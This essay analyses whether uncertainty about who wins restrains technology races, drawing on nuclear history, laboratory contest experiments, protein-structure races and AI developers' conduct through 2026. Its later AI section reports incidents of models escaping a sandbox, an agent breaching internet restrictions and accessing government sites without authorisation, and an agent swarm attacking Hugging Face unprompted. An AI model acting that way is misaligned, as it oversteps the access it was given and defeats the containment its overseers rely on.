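Open publication is also a poor measure of safety. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, kept the idea secret because he saw its military uses. In 1939 he urged Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet too, but Joliot-Curie's team published. Szilard kept quiet as a precaution, so the physicists who published in 1939 were being less careful. Ord notes that they had a reason to resist him because they wanted credit for their discoveries.

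The timing doesn't fit well either. Germany started a secret nuclear project in April 1939, when uncertainty was greatest, and German scientists published their discovery of neptunium in 1942, when the uncertainty had supposedly narrowed. The Soviet programme was less secretive than the American one throughout, perhaps because a country that is behind has less to lose from spies.

A country rich enough to back every approach can race at full speed without knowing which one is right. When the United States committed itself to building an atomic bomb, it didn't know which method of separating uranium-235 would work, so it tried all of them in parallel and developed a plutonium bomb as well. It finished the first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb within three days of each other. The Americans abandoned centrifuges, the most obvious method, because of practical problems. Small teams made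 them work after the war, and they became about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives.

The war is a simpler explanation for much of what changed. It began in Europe in September 1939, and the United States entered it in December 1941, nine months before its bomb programme received major funding. War with Germany made defeat look much worse, which raised enmity. In a tied race, a rise in enmity has the same effect as a rise in decisiveness. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to support nuclear research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

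The Trinity test is a weak example of two close rivals cutting corners, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. By July 1945 no competitor was close to a bomb, and the Americans were hurrying to finish before the war with Japan ended. Emery-Xu and colleagues also claim that spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance, but they give no figures. Total spending had grown more than a hundredfold, so the share spent on safety could have fallen while the amount rose. The project took at least one elaborate precaution, using early closed-circuit television to run what Ord describes as the world's first remotely operated plant, to protect workers from radiation while they extracted plutonium.

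### Four cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four other cases to illustrate their results about information. They classify each by whether capabilities were private or public and by how far the laggard trailed, or thought it trailed, a capable leader.

| Case | Capabilities | Gap | Risk taken by the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile race | Private | Large | High |
| South African nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |
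| Space Race | Public | Small | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans discovered that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was far behind, and that it might not have done so if Soviet claims had been true and public.

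But their own figures show that most of the build-up came later. The United States had 40 missiles when it learned it was ahead and over 1,000 by 1965. Orders placed before 1961 may account for some of these, but fear of being behind can't easily explain a 25-fold increase after that fear had proved false. The number of missiles also measures how fast a country was building, not how many precautions it took with each one.

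The Space Race has been cited as an example of close rivals who know that they are close. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it a high priority, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. The public demonstration of Soviet progress made the Americans hurry. However, a failed launch would mainly embarrass the country that attempted it, so this race lacked the risk of a shared disaster that gives competitors in the model a reason to be careful.

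South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without provoking rivals to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to secrecy. They classify the capability gap between South Africa and its adversaries as small, even though they name the two superpowers as those adversaries. By any ordinary measure, South Africa was much further behind them than the United States ever believed it was behind the Soviet Union. In their model, a weak competitor that knows only its own capability takes more risks than a strong one, which implies that South Africa would have been reckless. It was cautious because discovery could have brought isolation or retaliation, consequences that the model leaves out.

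The fourth case also has more than one possible explanation. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not race for them, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to public knowledge of how far behind the two countries were. But they also mention that the treaty offered its members peaceful nuclear technology and that a country that broke it risked strong retaliation. Either incentive could have kept a country from racing, whatever it knew about the gap.

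These cases include no comparison between a race with more luck and one with less, so they can't show whether path uncertainty restrains anyone. There is also only one case for each combination of information and gap, so any other difference between the four countries could explain the pattern just as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues rightly call the cases illustrations. A real test would start from a list of technology races compiled without regard to how they turned out.

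One case in their article would be hard to fit into the table. The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret, and its scientists feared that the United States would catch up, which suggests that they thought they were ahead. A competitor with private information and high capability should be careful, yet one of the programme's laboratories caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk.

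### Contests in the laboratory

In *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking*, Millner and Pratt (1989) varied the exponent *m* in Tullock's contest to change how much luck mattered while keeping everything else the same. Pairs of subjects competed for an $8 prize, with *m* = 1 in some contests and *m* = 3 in others. A player who spends twice as much as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time at *m* = 1 and eight-ninths of the time at *m* = 3.

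Subjects spent $2.24 on average at *m* = 1 and $3.34 at *m* = 3, so more luck reduced spending by a third. Millner and Pratt expected $2 and $6 and concluded that the theory had failed badly at *m* = 3. But if both players spent $6 on an $8 prize, each would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, whose *R* is the *m* used here, that players in equilibrium randomise and together spend no more than the value of the prize on average. The correct prediction is therefore at most $4 each, and they consider the experiment consistent with it.

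Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) made a cleaner comparison in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*. They objected that Millner and Pratt had given subjects a time interval in which to react to each other's spending, whereas the theory assumes that both choose at once. In their own experiment, each subject received 15 points per round and could spend any whole number of them to compete for a prize of 13 points. For 66 subjects the contest was a lottery with *m* = 1, and for 50 others whoever spent more always won. Everyone played 30 rounds and could consult a table of expected earnings. Subjects faced a new random opponent each round so that pairs could not learn to cooperate.

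| Prize | Decisiveness (*m*) | Predicted average spending | Actual average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| $8 | 3 | At most 4.00 | 3.34 |
| 13 points | 1 | 3 | 5.05 |
| 13 points | Infinite | 6 | 5.96 |

In the experiment by Potters and colleagues, theory predicted that subjects would spend half as much in a lottery, where luck helps decide the winner, as in a contest that the higher bidder always won. They spent only 15 percent less, or 23 percent less in the last ten rounds, when they had more experience. The difference in those last rounds is unlikely to be due to chance. Subjects spent almost exactly the predicted amount when the higher bid always won, but two-thirds more than predicted in the lottery. In about one lottery in five, the two players together spent more than the prize was worth, which should never happen in equilibrium.

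Overspending is common in experiments with Tullock's lottery, though not universal. Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, found that subjects with a table of expected payoffs behaved as the theory predicts at *m* = 1. However, only ten pairs took part, and each subject faced the same opponent repeatedly, which makes it easier to settle on low spending. Davis and Reilly (1998) found that subjects overspent both in a lottery and when the highest bid always won, and spent more in the second case. According to Potters and colleagues, the design of that experiment makes its results hard to compare with the theory, partly because four players competed, each with limited cash.

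Potters and colleagues suggest that some of their subjects were confused or made mistakes. This could explain why subjects overspent so much more in the lottery. A subject who picks a number from 0 to 15 at random spends 7.5 on average, which is much more than the 3 predicted for the lottery but not much more than the 6 predicted for the other contest. If a third of subjects did this and the rest followed the theory, average spending would be 4.5 in the lottery and 6.5 in the other contest. The actual averages in the last ten rounds were 4.5 and 5.9.

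Mistakes of this kind would make a technology race more dangerous. In theory, tied rivals take every precaution at *m* = 2, so any mistake makes them less safe. Suppose a third of competitors choose a safety level at random between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the others still do best with full safety, but the risk of disaster is about 24 percent instead of zero. Much of the protection that luck provides therefore depends on competitors understanding how little they gain by cutting corners.

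People can also take risks that lower their own chance of winning. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10 percent of subjects followed this strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Subjects took significantly less risk when they had fewer opponents and when they no longer saw what the winners had done. If subjects were imitating winners, competitors in a technology race could similarly copy a team that cut corners and avoided harm only by luck.

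### Doubtful prizes and long races

Some experiments include uncertainty without varying how much luck decides who wins. In *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent* (Öncüler and Croson, 2005), the winner received the prize only with some probability, which resembles a race for a technology that may not work. Subjects in the United States and Turkey responded to changes in the contest as theory predicts, but again spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount.

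Players in such a contest should spend less when there may be no prize, because they pay either way. The experiment therefore helps explain why governments were slow to pay for the atomic bomb. It doesn't suggest that they would have been careful with the bomb, since precautions matter only if the technology works.

In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), Zizzo tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which two firms must complete several stages to win a patent, and investment makes progress more likely but never certain. Tied competitors invested more when they were nearer the end, as the model predicts, but this may have been because subjects in general invested more as they progressed, whether or not they were tied. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and followers did not give up as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gives the theory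 only limited support.

This casts some doubt on predictions that depend on competitors responding precisely to the gap between them, including the claim that a laggard will gamble while the leader plays safe. But Zizzo's subjects chose how much to invest and had no precautions to give up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), a more recent laboratory study, examines firms' ability to use outside knowledge rather than how much luck decides the race.

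A direct test would be easy to run. Two subjects would each choose a safety level, a computer would draw a winner with the logistic formula, and a disaster would cost both of them their earnings. Only *m* would differ between groups. Judging by the lottery experiments, safety would probably fall as *m* rises, but from a starting point well below the full safety that the theory predicts at *m* = 2.

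### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists who want to publish first have to choose between speed and quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this choice in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experimental data can resolve. Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each protein was before anyone had solved its structure by using its characteristics to predict how often other scientists would cite the result.

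Attractive proteins, near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile), were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Researchers finished the attractive proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

To test whether attractive proteins were harder to solve well, Hill and Stein controlled for the size of each structure, which reduced the effect on quality by only about 10 percent. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about being first. Only 19 percent of these groups' structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 percent for other researchers. For these groups, quality fell less as proteins became more attractive, and they spent slightly longer on the attractive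 ones. In a survey experiment covering several fields, scientists randomly assigned to expect more competition planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

Together, these results are strong evidence that competition causes scientists to cut corners. They support the basic assumption that rivals trade care for speed, and the prediction that rivals are less careful when the prize is more valuable and there are more of them. But the proteins differed in how attractive the prize was, and therefore in how many rivals competed for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck.

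Luck matters in this field because the usual method of determining a protein's structure requires the protein to form crystals, and a single amino acid can decide whether it does. Hill and Stein measured the time from the collection of the experimental data to the deposit of the structure, when the crystals already exist and most of this luck is over. Working faster is then a fairly reliable way to be first, so the theory would predict the haste they found, and their finding doesn't show that luck fails to restrain rivals. Resolution, which depends on the crystals themselves, was also worse for attractive proteins, so teams probably settled for poorer crystals too. Comparing proteins that crystallise predictably with equally attractive ones that don't would come much closer to a test of path uncertainty.

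Losing one of these races is far from ruinous. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that come second receive 21 percent fewer citations. If citations were all that mattered and a disaster meant receiving none, enmity would be 0.21, and two tied teams in the logistic model would take every precaution until *m* reached about 9.5. Real teams rush anyway, most likely because a poor structure harms the team that publishes it much less than a disaster would. Other scientists have spent an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971 improving such structures, and most of the lost quality is eventually recovered, which would not be true after a catastrophe.

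### Racing drivers

A racing driver who takes too many risks may crash, so motor racing is closer than science to a contest in which carelessness ruins the prize. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, crashed more often when more competitors were capable of overtaking them in the rankings.

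This fits the prediction that competitors take more risks when they know that others are close. These drivers were defending a position, so it also shows that a leader can feel the pressure as well as a laggard. However, crashes are only a rough measure of carelessness, because a driver can take a foolish risk without crashing or crash through someone else's mistake. Much of the damage also falls on the driver who crashes, and the rivals behind may gain from it, whereas a disaster in the model harms everyone equally. Finally, drivers under pressure run in the same races as those with a comfortable lead and are exposed to the same engine failures and accidents. Comparing them therefore shows how closeness affects risk-taking when luck stays the same, but it doesn't show how luck affects the risks that close rivals take.

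## AI developers: how uncertain is the path, and do close rivals hold back?

Emery-Xu and colleagues started from their observation in 2022 that the leading AI laboratories published results on capabilities yet still invested significantly in safety. Laboratories still announce how well their models perform, but they now reveal little about how they make them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives no figure for the computing power used to train GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models of the first half of 2026.

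AI developers have continued to invest in safety. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring in late 2026, and was moving over 100 more people. These numbers don't show what share of Anthropic's effort goes into safety, or how much larger that share would be without rivals. A company can also spend a lot on safety and still cut corners, and in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners.

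Even if the observation is correct, it supports the theory only if luck strongly influences which developer wins, and if developers hold back for that reason.

### Who leads, and for how long

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

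The table shows which of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led from August 2025 to June 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores for their main models.

| Released | Leading model | Developer | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
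| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |

The leading model changed six times, but the lead passed from one company to another only twice, when Google overtook OpenAI in November and OpenAI retook the lead in December. The other four times, one OpenAI model overtook another. The median of seven weeks per model therefore makes it look as if the lead changed companies more often than it did.

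Some changes of lead are also measurement error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. But Epoch AI's revised scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Both scores have confidence intervals more than 11 points wide, so the two models are effectively level.

If close rivals keep overtaking each other with a little extra effort, the lead will change often even in a race that luck hardly affects, so frequent changes of lead don't show that luck matters much. In the logistic formula, *m* makes no difference while two developers are level, but a developer with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time at *m* = 2 and 98 percent at *m* = 20.

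Even without luck or extra effort, companies that take turns releasing models would also take turns leading. The top score in the table rose by 11 points in eight and a half months, or about 16 points a year. If two companies both keep up with this trend, a model released three months after its rival's will be about four points better.

So the count of 17 is very weak evidence about *m*. A better measure would be how often the developer that put more into its model also came out ahead.

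### Does more computing power win?

Compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest input to measure. A language model's ability to predict text improves in a fairly regular way as compute increases. Developers measure this ability as perplexity, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But the Turkish technology site Webtekno reports in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory may therefore know quite well how a bigger training run will change its model's perplexity without knowing whether the model will beat a rival's.

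Epoch AI's figures show that compute alone doesn't determine which AI developer comes out ahead. It estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, trained with less than a seventh of that amount by Epoch AI's estimate, and it scored 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used nearly identical amounts of training compute, but scored 145.0 and 140.6. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, and Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

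This isn't necessarily luck, since OpenAI may have known that its methods were better than xAI's. If so, GPT-5's higher score would not have surprised the people deciding how fast to go. Only the part of the result that a developer can't foresee counts towards a low *m*.

The same figures show why estimates of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, are so open to dispute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5 eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 in under five months, with about 1/119 of the compute. These comparisons imply very different rates of progress. I wouldn't put much weight on either, because xAI may have used its compute poorly, and a developer can catch up without inventing better methods by training on the outputs of a rival's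 model (distillation).

Whatever the reason, others catch up quickly. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) find that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Their organisation's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

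Short lags make a lead less valuable because the leader can't keep it for long. This reduces the temptation to hurry even if hurrying easily produces a lead, since in a tied race the value of winning and the decisiveness of the race affect that temptation only through their product.

### One approach, and one persistent gap

The developers near the top of the index also take much the same approach. They pretrain a large language model on an enormous amount of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They differ in data, engineering and emphasis, but none of them is betting on a fundamentally different kind of system. As in the model of shared approaches, their common doubt about whether this approach can lead to superintelligence gives none of them a reason to be careful. Uncertainty can restrain them only if it is about which of them will reach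 it first.

The gap between the United States and China is better evidence of how much luck matters in the race than the turnover at the top. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and its scores up to June 2026 continue the pattern. If Chinese developers had had a one in five chance of taking the lead at each of the 17 changes of lead, there would have been only about a 2 percent chance of American models taking all 17. If luck played a large part, Chinese developers should have led at least briefly, even with fewer advanced chips.

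Luck may well decide which of two American companies leads in a given month, but it has not yet made up for a lag of several months.

### Caution that depends on rivals

By early 2026, both leading companies had made some of their caution depend on what their competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs, to say that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

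Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development to wait for adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This policy is hard to reconcile with strong path uncertainty. If cutting corners barely improved a company's chances, pausing would barely hurt them, whether or not the company had a lead. The policy fits much better with races where luck matters little, in which a company can safely be careful when it is well ahead but not when its rivals are close. OpenAI's clause is more ambiguous, because a company could relax its rules without thinking that speed would help it win. Holding back a dangerous system prevents less harm once a rival has released a similar one.

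Anthropic did hold back when it thought it was ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei as writing that the company withheld its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The new policy would lead one to expect this, and the logistic model predicts it for a leader with a clear gap.

### OpenAI slows down after accidents

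In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and suspended research in which its frontier models could run code or use the internet, as TechSpot reports. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader reason. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he said the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

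Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it applied the safeguards in its 186-page report.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno links this pause to a series of security breaches. In one, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service; others involved unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. Reuters also reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

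These are real acts of restraint by a company with close rivals, but all of them followed evidence of danger. None of the explanations mentions doubt about whether moving faster brings an advantage. OpenAI described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal. The theory of path uncertainty would predict as much caution before an accident as after one, because the benefit of neglecting safety is low throughout. In the logistic game, a competitor also knows exactly how risky its choices are, so it could learn nothing from an accident. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like that of a company that discovered it was less safe than it had thought.

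OpenAI may also have had a practical motive. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of capacity gives up less by pausing a training run if it can use the same computers to serve customers.

### Amodei's case for pacing

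In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the second was that an incident in July had shown what badly aligned systems could do. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

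The argument about self-improvement is almost the reverse of path uncertainty, since it assumes that a company that lets AI build the next AI will move much faster. In Amodei's account, a delay can now improve safety more than it could in 2023. He thinks the pause some people proposed then made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful AI models from the weak ones of the time. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In the formal models, this means that each unit of lost performance yields more safety, which can justify caution even in a decisive race.

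Amodei doesn't ask any company to bear the full commercial burden alone. His plan relies on companies coordinating, with government support, so that they gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The only step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did was to admit outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the one that prompted the essay.

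Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese newspaper's complaint that the plan was meant to curb China's development. With that phrase, Trump described a race with very high stakes but did not say whether a small lead would win it.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the theory, because no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised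 not to use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones for the first 14 days after training.

This company took precautions in a close race before anything forced it to. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the essay, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. His stated reasons were better protection against theft of the model and better alignment.

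Reputation is another possible explanation. Anthropic went public on November 19, eleven days before Amodei published the essay. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October prospectus. The post also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can check the delay. It concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

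Amodei (2026) openly treats reputation as part of the strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. If careful companies attract better staff, safety slows them less than the models assume, and a company may take precautions even when luck plays no part. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, which makes others race too. Amodei himself accepts, however, that a company can set the example without being in the lead.

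The delay is also small. At 16 points a year, six weeks is about 1.8 points on Epoch AI's index and 14 days is about 0.6, both far less than the uncertainty in any one model's score. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, which recovers some of the lost time. Häggström had compared the original plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near a cliff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

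Regulation gave both companies another reason to show restraint. Amodei wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before any company uses a new frontier model to build its successor. On the same day, OpenAI called for shared standards so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage, and said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Companies that expect rules may want to help write them, and a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects the largest companies would use such rules to shut out competitors. But whatever a company hoped to gain from the details of a law, it wouldn't need its rivals to slow down too if it believed speed hardly mattered.

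Google seems to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding something back.

Companies' stated reasons are limited evidence, because a company that privately thought the race was mostly luck would be unlikely to tell its investors, and the people who decide may not think in these terms at all. Even so, companies cite danger when explaining why they slowed down, and their statements about speed describe the disadvantages of slowing down.

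### Would a head start settle the race?

The strongest case that the race is decisive rests on the time that serious precautions would take. If Amodei is right that safety needs an extra year or two, a company that alone took this time would fall further behind its American rivals than Chinese developers are on average, and no Chinese model has led since 2023. In the logistic model, tied rivals with an enmity of 1 keep every precaution only if a developer that dropped them all would win at most 88 percent of races against a careful rival it was tied with. At an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 98 percent. Judging by the Chinese record, a head start of one or two years might well win more than 88 percent of races, and perhaps more than 98 percent.

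The developers' statements also support this. Besides OpenAI's remark about competitive cost, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have reasons to exaggerate what they sacrifice for safety, but doing so in a prospectus would risk misleading investors.

But a company can lead an index in a given month without winning the race. OpenAI led with GPT-4 for about a year, the longest lead any company has had, and then lost first place to Anthropic in February 2024. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months in 2026 and was still level with OpenAI in June. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by only 2.5. A six-week delay would then reduce its chance against an equal rival from 50 to about 47 percent. A laboratory with a two-year head start would win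 86 percent of the time, just under the limit of 88 percent, so two tied companies could both take the full two years. With a third equal competitor, they would cut some of that time, to a safety level of about 0.82. Gan's figure of 2.5 rests on assumptions, not measurement.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8 percent on the morning it became news, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. OpenAI now rejects the idea of a race with a "sole winner" in favour of an industry in which many companies can succeed, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. If many companies do succeed, developers have less to lose from coming second, which would restrain them even if every lead were decisive.

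I find the evidence from GPT-4 the most persuasive of these points, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Rivals caught up with GPT-4 because OpenAI's lead did little to speed up its own research. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. The company with the best model then also has the best tool for building the next one. If a lead now speeds up the leader's research, the same one-year gap could grow until rivals can't close it.
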